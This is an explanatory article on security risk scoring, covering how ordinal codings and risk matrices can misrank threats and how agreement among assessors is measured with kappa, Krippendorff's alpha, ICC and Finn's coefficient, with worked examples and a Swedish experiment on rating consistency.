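Suppose threat A is difficult to carry out but would be disastrous, so an owner rates its feasibility at level 2 ("Low") and its impact at level 5 ("Very High"). Threat B is easier to carry out but somewhat less harmful, so its feasibility is rated at level 3 ("Medium") and its impact at level 4 ("High"). The team multiplies each threat's two level numbers to get its risk score, and can treat only one threat.

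With the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, A scores 2 × 5 = 10 and B scores 3 × 4 = 12, so B gets the money. With the codes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, A scores 2 × 10 = 20 and B scores 3 × 5 = 15, so A gets the money. Both codings keep the levels in order, and the owner's answers are the same in both cases.

Several other codings are possible. The table includes NIST's codes and two codings that Krisper lists, one that doubles at each level and one that numbers the levels from the top down.

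| Codes, from "Very Low" to "Very High" | Threat A | Threat B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 20 | 15 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 32 | 32 | Tie |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a low score means a high risk) | 4 | 6 | A |
| 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 20 | 40 | B |

The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising, because it puts A first even though it has the same equal steps as the first row and differs only in numbering the worst level 1 instead of 5. Many organisations number their priorities this way, with "priority 1" as the most urgent.

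If the codes are positive and rise with severity, A leads when the code for level 5 divided by the code for level 4 is larger than the code for level 3 divided by the code for level 2. The first coding gives 5/4, which is smaller than 3/2, while the second gives 10/5, which is larger than 3/2. The ranking therefore depends on whether "Very High" is proportionally further above "High" than "Medium" is above "Low", which the owner never specified.

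Some comparisons do not depend on the coding. If one threat is at least as high as another on both scales and higher on one of them, it ranks higher under every coding with positive, rising codes. A grid of five feasibility levels and five impact levels has 25 cells, which form 300 pairs. In 200 of those pairs, one cell is at least as high as the other on both scales. In the remaining 100, one threat is easier to carry out and the other is more harmful, and either can rank higher depending on the codes chosen for the two scales.

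Real threats may not be spread evenly over the grid. If the most damaging attacks also tend to be the hardest, as with A and B, the results of most comparisons will depend on the coding. FRAME's formula multiplies a calculated likelihood by a coded impact, so its results can also depend on how impact is coded.

### Finding better codes

A team could try to estimate the distances between levels instead of assuming them. In *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, Sönning (2024) points out that psychologists have estimated how far apart people perceive verbal labels to be, and that researchers can use those estimates as numeric codes for the labels. In a systematic review of linguistic research, he found that authors almost universally assigned equally spaced whole numbers instead. The one exception he knew of was a paper by Sharoff on classifying texts into genres.

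Such estimates would give the codes some basis in evidence. But they describe how people read the labels, and the gap they perceive between "High" and "Very High" may not match any difference in dollars or injuries.

For its own scores, OWASP also suggests comparing the model's ratings with those of a team of experts and adjusting the scores until the ratings match. This may produce a ranking that the organisation finds sensible, but the adjusted scores will reflect any errors the experts made, and a different team might have led to different scores. The formula therefore cannot serve as an independent check on these experts' judgements.

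Simple arithmetic with levels has a sound basis in one case, when each step up a scale multiplies the harm by the same factor. The level numbers then behave like logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. For example, in the ISO 26262 standard's hazard analysis for cars, as Krisper describes it, the assessor rates severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and adds the ranks.

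Wide levels still lose a lot of precision. Suppose a firm uses tenfold steps for both the loss from an attack and its yearly frequency. One attack costs $12,000 and happens about once in eight years, for an average of $1,500 a year. Another costs $95,000 and happens nine times in ten years, for an average of $85,500 a year. Both attacks have the same loss level and the same frequency level, so they get the same score, although the second costs 57 times as much per year on average.

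### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid multiplication by using a risk matrix, a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of impact along the other. Each cell contains a priority, often coloured from green to red. In NIST's matrix, "Low" likelihood with "Very High" impact gives "Moderate" risk, and so does "Moderate" likelihood with "High" impact. If the team treats feasibility as likelihood, threats A and B tie.

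The matrix shows the trade-off between likelihood and impact, but someone has to decide which level to put in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied the mathematical consequences and reached four conclusions.

First, matrices have poor resolution, so very different risks can receive the same rating, as the two attacks with tenfold levels did. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

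Second, a matrix can give the smaller risk the higher rating. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, rated with a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. An ounce counts as negligible damage, so the first leak is rated a medium risk, while the ten-pound spill is rated a high one. Over a week, however, the first leak releases 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

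The fraud attack on the bank has the same structure, since small payments add up to a large sum over a year. A matrix with a separate frequency scale is meant to account for repetition, but it fails if the top level covers everything from weekly to hourly events.

Errors become systematic when likely events tend to do little harm and harmful events tend to be unlikely. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because they can lead to worse decisions than random choice. In a small invented example, the matrix has two levels each for probability and loss, with boundaries at a 50% chance per year and a loss of $500,000. A threat below both boundaries is "Low", and one above exactly one of them is "Medium".

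| Threat | Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| Poisoning of the training data | 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Repeated evasion | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The matrix ranks the poisoning attack last, although its expected loss is more than twice that of either other threat. A team that picked one threat at random to treat first would choose the poisoning attack a third of the time, but a team that started with the "Medium" threats never would.

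Cox's third conclusion is that risk categories do not contain the information needed to allocate a budget well, which is the cost of each defence and how much it reduces the risk. For example, OWASP calculates that a firm that spends $100,000 to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to recover its money, which could not be calculated from ratings of "High" and "Low".

Fourth, both the inputs and the outputs require subjective interpretation. Cox notes that nobody can objectively assign a severity category when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may obtain opposite ratings of the same quantitative risk. For example, if an attack would cost $10,000 in most cases and $10 million in a few, one assessor might rate the usual outcome and another the worst. NIST's descriptions refer to effects that "could be expected", which does not make clear which outcome to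 rate.

A well-designed matrix avoids some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's condition of weak consistency, under which every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. This condition still allows errors between neighbouring categories, where a team with a limited budget often has to choose. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that a review of papers from that industry found inconsistent colours in most of their matrices, so that some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

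Levels also hide how far apart scores are. NIST's guide illustrates numerical scoring with bands that include 36–70 and 71–85, and says that the difference between 70 and 71 is insignificant while the difference between 36 and 70 is significant. If the team keeps only the band, 70 and 71 get different levels, while 36 and 70 get the same one. The guide cautions that the choice of band for a borderline risk could significantly affect priorities.

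### Criticism of scoring methods, and a reply

Hubbard and Evans extended the criticism from matrices to scoring methods in general in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). They argued that the benefit users see in these methods is probably illusory in most cases, and gave four reasons. The methods usually ignore what psychologists know about biases in judging risk. People interpret the verbal labels very inconsistently, both from person to person and from one time to another. Users treat the codes as though they were on a ratio scale. Simple scores rarely account for correlations, such as one weakness that makes several attacks possible at once.

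The third reason follows from the arithmetic above and doesn't need an experiment. The second is a claim about people's behaviour, and its strength for severity ratings is less certain because much of the research on verbal labels concerns probabilities. Hubbard had already criticised the methods in a book, where, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), he noted that many standards endorse them and thousands of people hold certificates in them. This popularity shows that the methods are easy to adopt but is poor evidence that they improve decisions. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether matrices lead to better decisions.

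Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, but Krisper would replace them entirely with ranges and probability distributions.

Talbot, a risk consultant who defends matrices, accepts most of the critics' findings within the scope of their studies, but objects that they examine poorly defined matrices without the information practitioners bring to them. That is a fair point about random pairs of hazards, because a team that already knows its threats might notice that the fuel leak never stops and correct the rating. But the correction then comes from the team's knowledge, and the matrix has contributed little. Experience with a matrix also doesn't automatically reveal its mistakes. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe a lack of objective verification and potentially perverse outcomes as problems with using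 matrices for public warnings.

### Do averages of ordinal ratings cause errors?

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long averaged ordinal answers, such as those to Likert items, on which people choose a level from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Strictly speaking, an average requires an interval scale. Norman (2010) defended the practice in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*. He argued that the common statistical tests are robust, meaning that they usually give the right answer even when the data violate their assumptions. He wrote that researchers could use them with Likert data, small samples and skewed distributions without fear of reaching the wrong conclusion.

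Norman supported this with earlier simulation studies and a comparison of his own. He took patients' answers to rating scales and calculated both Pearson's correlation, which treats the answers as true quantities, and Spearman's, which uses only their order. The two were almost identical, even after he regrouped the answers into fewer and less evenly spaced levels.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) challenged the defence. Among the articles they examined in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", every one that analysed ordinal data treated the levels as quantities. They showed that this can lead researchers to find a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse one, so that the group with the lower true average appears to have the higher one. Averaging several ordinal questions did not solve the problem.

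A reversal can happen because the top level has no upper limit. Suppose a firm defines "Medium" as a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, "High" as $100,000 to $1 million and "Very High" as anything more. Three assessors estimate the losses from two attacks, and the team codes the levels from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Estimated losses | Average loss | Levels | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | $50,000; $2 million; $10 million | About $4 million | 3, 5, 5 | 4.33 |
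| Model theft | $1.2 million from all three | $1.2 million | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The data leak has more than three times the average estimated loss but the lower average level, because its one low estimate reduces the average level and the scale does not show how high the other two estimates are.

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), on Kruschke's website Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, uses real viewer ratings to compare two films in two ways. One analysis treats the ratings as quantities. The other uses an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each viewer's opinion lies somewhere on a continuous scale and estimates where the boundaries between the levels fall. The analyses give strong but opposite answers about which film viewers preferred, and the ordered-probit model matches the pattern of ratings much better.

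Norman showed that treating levels as quantities often does little harm, but Liddell and Kruschke showed that it sometimes does serious harm, which can't be reliably detected from the averages alone. The risk is greatest when answers cluster at one end of the scale or when opinions about one item vary much more than opinions about another. Both seem plausible for severity ratings, since assessors may call many attacks "High" and disagree widely about the unfamiliar ones. Anyone who compares groups of ratings can avoid this risk with modest effort by using ordinal models, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a practical guide to fitting them with free software.

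### Why products need a stronger defence

Norman's argument would not justify multiplying feasibility by impact, even if he were entirely right about averages. He was defending tests that look for patterns in many answers, where uneven spacing may have little effect. A threat ranking compares individual scores, and one reversed pair can change which attack the team treats. The codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 have a correlation of 0.93 if each level occurs equally often. A researcher studying general patterns might reasonably treat them as interchangeable, but they rank threats A and B in opposite orders.

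Products also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose the five levels are equally spaced, so averages are legitimate. Threat C has "Very Low" feasibility and "Very High" impact, while threat D has "Low" feasibility and "Medium" impact.

| Codes | Product for C | Product for D | Average for C | Average for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 5 | 4.5 |

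The second coding adds 2 to every code, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Ranking by average puts C ahead with both codings, but ranking by product puts D first with one and C first with the other. Multiplication therefore requires both equal spacing and a true zero, a point that stands for no harm or no chance of success.

Coding the lowest level as 0 does not make it a true zero. If NIST's codes were multiplied, a catastrophic attack with "Very Low" likelihood would score 0 × 10 = 0, the same as a trivial attack with the same likelihood. NIST's matrix avoids part of this problem by rating the catastrophic attack's risk as "Low" and the trivial attack's risk as "Very Low".

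Ordinal models do not supply the missing zero either. An ordered-probit model can estimate how far apart the opinions behind the ratings are on an underlying scale, but the analyst chooses that scale's zero by convention.

Probability and money have true zeros. If threat A has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million loss and threat B has a 20% chance of causing a $2 million loss, the expected losses are $500,000 and $400,000. Converting both to Swiss francs multiplies them by the same exchange rate, so A's expected loss remains larger.

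## How is agreement among assessors measured?

Researchers measure agreement by asking several assessors to rate the same threats separately and calculating a coefficient from the ratings. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement by that coefficient's definition, and 0 usually means no more agreement than chance would produce. Some coefficients ignore differences between ratings that others count as disagreement, so the same ratings can score 1 on one coefficient and below 0 on another.

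In an invented example, two assessors rate four threats from 1 ("Very Low") to 5 ("Very High").

| Threat | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 1 | 2 |
| Model theft | 2 | 3 |
| Evasion | 3 | 4 |
| Poisoning | 4 | 5 |

They put the threats in the same order but never choose the same level, because assessor 2 always answers one level higher.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

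Percentage agreement is the number of threats on which the assessors choose the same level, divided by the total number of threats. Here it is 0 ÷ 4 = 0%. It ignores the size of a disagreement, so "High" against "Very High" counts the same as "Very Low" against "Very High".

It also makes no allowance for luck. As Banerjee and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, explain, two people will match on some items by chance even if they have no tendency to judge alike. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

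κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, the researcher multiplies the two assessors' shares of ratings at each level and adds the products. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each account for a quarter of each assessor's ratings. Only one assessor used level 1, and only one used level 5, so their products are zero. The chance agreement is 3 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.1875, and kappa is (0 − 0.1875) ÷ (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23. The negative value means that the assessors matched less often than expected by chance.

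McHugh, in an introduction to kappa for health researchers, questions its correction for chance agreement. The correction is based on how often assessors would agree if they guessed on every item, which trained assessors rarely do, so kappa may understate their agreement. She recommends calculating both kappa and percent agreement.

Both measures ignore the order of severity levels, which is a more basic flaw. Kappa also tends to fall as the number of levels rises, as *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)* notes, so kappa values from three-level and five-level scales are not comparable. Kappa is better suited to unordered answers, or to yes-or-no decisions such as whether to treat a threat.

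### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Weighted kappa takes order into account by counting distant levels as a worse disagreement than neighbouring ones:

Weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the disagreement on a threat is the number of levels between the two ratings. Quadratic weights square that number. The assessors are one level apart on every threat, so their average observed disagreement is 1 with both weightings. To calculate the disagreement expected by chance, the researcher pairs each of assessor 1's ratings with each of assessor 2's, which makes 16 pairs. Across these pairs, the average difference is 1.5 and the average squared difference is 3.5.

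- Linear weights: 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33
- Quadratic weights: 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71

The choice of weights changes the result by more than a factor of two, so a weighted kappa means little unless the report names the weights. Quadratic weights penalise small differences only lightly, because a gap of four levels counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. This is unhelpful if a one-level difference decides whether a team treats a threat or ignores it.

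Cohen's kappa and its weighted form compare two assessors. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, and it can handle missing ratings, which is useful when busy specialists skip questions. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

This resembles weighted kappa, but the expected disagreement comes from pooling all the ratings and pairing each one with every other, regardless of who gave it. For the eight ratings here, the average squared difference between these pairs is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.43 = 0.71.

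That version treats the levels as evenly spaced. Alpha also has an ordinal version, which measures the distance between two levels by counting ratings: half of those at each of the two levels, plus all of those at any level in between. One rating is at level 1 and two are at level 2, so the distance between these levels is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Levels 2 and 3 have two ratings each, so their distance is 2. The average squared distance is 3.125 within the four threats and 11.57 among all pairs, which gives an alpha of 0.73. (A nominal version, which ignores order as Cohen's kappa does, gives −0.12.)

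The ordinal version suits severity levels because it doesn't require assigning numbers to them. But its distances depend on how often assessors use each level, so the distance between "High" and "Very High" can change when someone adds threats to the list.

### The intraclass correlation and Finn's coefficient

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variation in ratings into parts. One part comes from real differences between threats, as the assessors see them. Another comes from assessors who generally rate higher or lower than their colleagues. The rest, called the residual, comes from disagreements about particular threats and from random slips. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the two main versions for this situation, in which V stands for variance:

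ICC for absolute agreement = V(threats) ÷ [V(threats) + V(assessors) + V(residual)]

ICC for consistency = V(threats) ÷ [V(threats) + V(residual)]

The consistency version ignores a constant difference between assessors. In the example, assessor 2 rates every threat exactly one point higher than assessor 1, so the residual is zero and the other two variances can be calculated directly from the average ratings. The threats' averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with a variance of 1.67. The assessors' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 0.5.

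- Absolute agreement: 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77
- Consistency: 1.67 ÷ 1.67 = 1

In real data the residual is rarely zero and inflates the variance of the averages, so statistical software subtracts its contribution. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to report both versions when assessors differ systematically, because the gap between the versions reflects that difference.

Finn's coefficient leaves out the variation between threats. It compares the spread of ratings for each threat with the spread that would result if assessors picked levels at random:

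Finn's coefficient = 1 − (average variance within a threat ÷ variance of random ratings)

AgreeStat's *Finn's Coefficient of Reliability* gives the variance of random ratings on a scale with q levels as (q² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 2 for five levels. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so Finn's coefficient is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

| Measure | Result | What counts as disagreement | Use with severity levels |
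|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | Any difference | Easy to understand, but ignores order and chance |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Any difference, compared with chance | Better for yes-or-no decisions |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 | The number of levels apart | Two assessors, evenly spaced levels |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | The square of that number | As above, if small differences matter little |
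| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.73 | Squared distance in rank | Any number of assessors, no coding needed |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Constant differences and the residual | Any number of assessors, but depends on the coding |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | The residual only | As above, if constant differences do not matter |
| Finn's coefficient | 0.75 | Variance within each threat | Threats that nearly all deserve the same level |

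The ICC depends on the coding because it treats the numbers as quantities. If the team codes the five levels as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the ICC for absolute agreement falls from 0.77 to 0.61 and the ICC for consistency falls from 1 to 0.77. The ordinal alpha stays at 0.73 because recoding changes neither the order of the levels nor the number of ratings at each one.

### Same ranking, different decisions

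Whether the two assessors agree well enough depends on how the team will use the ratings. If it has money to treat only the most severe threat, their agreement is sufficient, because both rate poisoning as the most severe. In that case, the ICC for consistency is the relevant figure in the table, and its value of 1 is reassuring. An ordinary correlation would also be 1, even if one assessor's ratings were systematically higher, which is why the textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* calls correlation useless for detecting systematic error.

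Suppose instead that the team treats every threat rated 4 or higher. Assessor 1 would treat only poisoning, and assessor 2 would treat poisoning and evasion. The team can recode each rating as "treat" or "leave" and compare the decisions. The assessors agree on three of the four threats, or 75%. Assessor 1 treats a quarter of the threats and assessor 2 treats half, so the chance agreement is (1/4 × 1/2) + (3/4 × 1/2) = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

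Moving the threshold would not help, since the assessors' ratings would fall on opposite sides of it for exactly one threat wherever it was set. The ICC for absolute agreement partly reflects the problem, because it falls when one assessor rates higher than the other. But it does not show how many decisions would change, which depends on how many threats lie near the threshold.

Even for ranking, the consistency figure is only reassuring if one person rates the whole list. If assessor 1 rates evasion and assessor 2 rates model theft, both threats could get a 3 even though both assessors consider evasion worse. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) discuss such incomplete designs, which large studies often use to spread the workload, and criticize earlier guidelines for overlooking them.

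A constant difference between assessors is also easier to correct than other disagreements. Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2018), in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, point out that calibrating the assessors may remove part of it. If so, the ICC for absolute agreement underestimates the agreement a team could achieve in practice. Karlzén et al. therefore reported both versions of the ICC for the threat ratings in their experiment.

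### One assessor or the average of several

Each version of the ICC also comes in a single-rating and an average-rating form. The single-rating form, used above, describes how dependable one assessor's ratings are. The average-rating form describes the average of k assessors, and it divides the unwanted variation by k:

Average-rating ICC = V(threats) ÷ [V(threats) + (V(assessors) + V(residual)) ÷ k]

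For the two assessors, this is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.5 ÷ 2) = 0.87, compared with 0.77 for a single rating. The assessors agree no better than before. The higher figure reflects the fact that an average of two people depends less on either of them. (Whether that gain is worth the cost of more assessors is a separate matter.)

With many assessors, the single-rating and average-rating forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can give opposite impressions of agreement. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The single-rating ICC was 0.31 and the average-rating ICC was 0.99. Another 265 people would probably produce almost the same averages, but one person's rating is a poor predictor of another's.

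Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, recommend choosing the form of ICC that matches how people will use the ratings. If one system owner will fill in the questionnaire, as in FRAME, the single-rating ICC is appropriate, however many people took part in the study. If a paper reports an ICC of 0.9 without naming the form, that figure may be the reliability of the average rating from a panel too large for an ordinary team to assemble.

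### When nearly all threats get the same rating

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can be low even when the assessors hardly disagree. It measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between threats, so if the threats barely differ, small disagreements make up most of the variation.

An example by Finn, which AgreeStat reproduces, shows the effect. Five judges rate four items on a five-level scale. Of their 20 ratings, 17 are a 2 and the other three are one level away. Finn's coefficient is 0.925, but the single-rating ICC for absolute agreement is only about 0.05.

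Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when assessors give almost every threat the same rating. Suppose two assessors each rate 95 of 100 threats "High" and the other five "Medium", but choose different exceptions. They agree on 90 threats. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *The clubfoot assessment protocol* relies on percentage agreement in such cases. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. The researchers could not calculate kappa for five other items because all the ratings were identical.

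This matters in security because assessors often use only part of a scale. When Karlzén and colleagues asked assessors to rate the probability of 23 threats on a five-level scale, 79% of the ratings fell in the lowest two levels. They caution that none of their ICCs compensates for this clustering.

Finn's coefficient avoids the problem but can be too high. If both assessors rate every threat "High", it equals 1, although their ratings cannot be used to rank the threats. It also rises when a scale has levels that nobody uses. The ratings in the four-threat example give 0.75 on a five-level scale, but the same ratings on a ten-level scale would give 1 − 0.5 ÷ 8.25 = 0.94. Assessors who avoid the extremes out of habit would therefore appear to agree well.

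A low ICC and a high Finn's coefficient for the same ratings usually mean that the assessors give similar levels but do not reliably distinguish the threats. The threats may be alike, or the scale may be too coarse to show how they differ. A table of how often the assessors used each level helps a reader interpret the result. A study is less likely to produce this result if it includes some clearly mild and some clearly disastrous threats. But including them also raises the ICC, because extreme cases are easy to tell apart, so the ICC may overstate the reliability of ratings by a team whose threats are all fairly serious.

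### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from a few threats is a rough estimate of how well the assessors would agree on others. A confidence interval shows how rough. McHugh gives an approximate 95% interval for kappa:

κ ± 1.96 × √[P(1 − P) ÷ (n(1 − C)²)]

P is the observed agreement, C is the chance agreement and n is the number of items. For the "treat" or "leave" decisions, P is 0.75, C is 0.5 and kappa is 0.5. The table shows the interval for longer lists with the same proportions.

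| Number of threats | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.35 to 1.35 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

The first interval extends above 1, the highest value kappa can take. Four threats are too few for the formula, and far too few to support any conclusion about the assessors. McHugh recommends at least 30 comparisons, but even with 40, the interval runs from weak to fairly strong agreement. Lambros and Wilson's comparison of expert votes with incident records covered only 20 risks, which helps explain its wide interval.

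McHugh sees little need for a confidence interval around percentage agreement because it is a direct measure, not an estimate. This holds for the threats in the study, but a team that wants to predict how often its assessors will agree on future threats needs an interval for this figure too.

The number of assessors also matters. Koo and Li suggest at least three assessors and 30 varied items. Two colleagues who trained together may agree far better than two strangers, and adding more threats would not reveal this. Ten Hove and colleagues argue in their guidelines that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat the assessors in a study as the only ones of interest. *krippendorffsalpha* describes a software package that calculates intervals for alpha by bootstrapping, or recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the data.

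### Verbal labels such as "moderate"

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word, but the labels vary. A kappa of 0.55 is "moderate" on the widely used bands of Landis and Koch, which run from "slight" to "almost perfect" in steps of 0.2, but McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. An ICC of 0.77, the result for the four threats, is "good" according to Koo and Li, who reserve "excellent" for values above 0.90. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* credits its bands to Koo and Li, but its "excellent" band starts at 0.75 and would include 0.77.

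The bands differ because they are conventions rather than limits derived from the consequences of disagreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses the Landis and Koch bands but calls them arbitrary. McHugh's stricter limit reflects her concern that unreliable data could harm patients. A team sorting threats for a first discussion could reasonably accept less agreement than one deciding which threats to ignore for a year.

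Authors also apply bands designed for one coefficient to others. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, tested the effect by calculating up to 20 coefficients for each of four data sets. In one artificial set, in which four raters judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the ICC was 0.16 and Finn's coefficient was 0.92. The Landis and Koch label for these ratings ranged from "slight" to "almost perfect", depending on the coefficient.

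In their later guidelines, the same researchers warn that defenders of a rating method could search for the coefficient that makes it look most consistent. Choosing the coefficient before collecting the ratings prevents this. Publishing the ratings also helps, because readers can then calculate another coefficient or test the threshold that matters to them.

### Testing the same assessor twice

To measure intra-rater agreement, researchers use a test-retest design. An assessor rates a set of threats, waits, and rates the same threats again without seeing her first answers. The descriptions and the scale stay the same, but the threats appear in a new order to make it harder for her to repeat a remembered sequence of ratings. The researchers then calculate the usual coefficients, comparing her two sets of ratings as they would compare the ratings of two assessors.

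Koo and Li advise always using the ICC for absolute agreement when the same assessor repeats the ratings. If assessor 1 rated the four threats 1, 2, 3, 4 in March and 2, 3, 4, 5 in September, the ICC for consistency would be 1 even though she had raised every rating by one point. A threshold of 4 would then have led to different decisions in the two months.

The hardest choice is how long to wait before the assessor repeats the questionnaire. After a day, she may remember her answers and repeat them, which makes her judgement look more stable than it is. After a year, the system or her knowledge of attacks may have changed, so a different rating may be justified. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that US guidance on patient questionnaires treats the interval as a key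 consideration.

Security researchers have left very different intervals between first and repeat ratings. Karlzén and colleagues left one to two weeks between two questionnaires to limit recollection, but they also changed the format of the threat descriptions, so their study was not a pure retest. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, waited nine months before asking people to score the same software flaws again. After nine months, people are less likely to remember individual answers, but their knowledge and working habits have had more time to change.

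Whatever the interval between the two rounds, the assessor may remember her earlier answers, or the system or her knowledge of it may have changed. A long list of similar threats makes individual answers harder to remember. Fixed written scenarios keep the system the same, although the assessor may still learn something new. After the second round, researchers can also ask her which answers she remembered and what new information she used, and then analyse those threats separately.

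A retest also helps explain disagreement between assessors. If each assessor rates each threat only once, the residual in the ICC mixes lasting differences of opinion with momentary slips, and only repeated ratings can separate the two. If assessors often contradict their own earlier answers, part of the disagreement between them is noise, and discussing whose opinion is right will not remove it. If each assessor's ratings are stable but the assessors still disagree, they probably hold different assumptions about the harm or read the levels differently, and they can compare those directly.

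## How far do security specialists agree when they rate described threats?

Security researchers who read the same threat descriptions agree moderately about severity. In the most detailed experiment, they agreed much less about probability. The evidence comes mainly from three small experiments at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, in which participants rated ordinary information-security threats. One assessor's severity ratings predicted a colleague's only loosely, but the average rating from ten or more assessors was fairly reliable.

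### Fourteen assessors and 23 threats

In the 2018 experiment, Karlzén and colleagues invented a financial company with new internal software for paying its suppliers, and described 23 threats to it. The assessors were 14 researchers at the agency, most of them with doctorates, who worked on information security and IT management, human factors or telecommunications. They rated the severity of each threat from 1 to 5, and the probability of it occurring in the next year in five bands, from under 1% to over 50%.

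Every assessor rated all 23 threats twice, one to two weeks apart. One questionnaire described each threat in prose, and the other used a table with fields such as the agent, the vulnerability, the action and the consequences. Half of the assessors began with the prose. The results below are 95% confidence intervals for the ICC, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the threats.

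| Rating | Prose, consistency | Prose, absolute agreement | Table, consistency | Table, absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, one assessor | 0.338–0.663 | 0.215–0.548 | 0.204–0.518 | 0.149–0.440 |
| Severity, average of 14 | 0.877–0.965 | 0.794–0.944 | 0.782–0.938 | 0.711–0.917 |
| Probability, one assessor | 0.057–0.281 | 0.042–0.229 | 0.039–0.244 | 0.034–0.217 |
| Probability, average of 14 | 0.459–0.846 | 0.383–0.806 | 0.365–0.819 | 0.328–0.795 |

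A rough conversion makes the consistency figures easier to picture. If two assessors' ratings have a correlation of r and follow a bell curve, the chance that they put two randomly chosen threats in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For r = 0.5, near the middle of the interval for severity in prose, the chance is two in three. Coin tosses would give one in two. The whole interval corresponds to 61–73% of pairs, and the interval for probability in prose to only 52–59%. (On a five-level scale many pairs would tie, so these percentages are only a guide.)

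Karlzén and colleagues conclude that probability is much harder to rate than severity, at least for these threats. The choice of threats probably explains part of the difference, because most of the probability ratings fell in the lowest two bands, which by itself lowers an ICC. In an earlier experiment at the agency, which used a wider range of incidents, probability ratings were nearly as consistent as severity ratings.

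### Different starting points on the scale

For severity in prose, the interval for one assessor drops from 0.338–0.663 to 0.215–0.548 when constant differences between assessors count as disagreement. Karlzén and colleagues take this drop of about 0.1 as a sign that people's personal scales start and end in different places. One person may rate every threat about a level higher than another does, perhaps because of a general habit in filling in questionnaires or a stronger aversion to risk.

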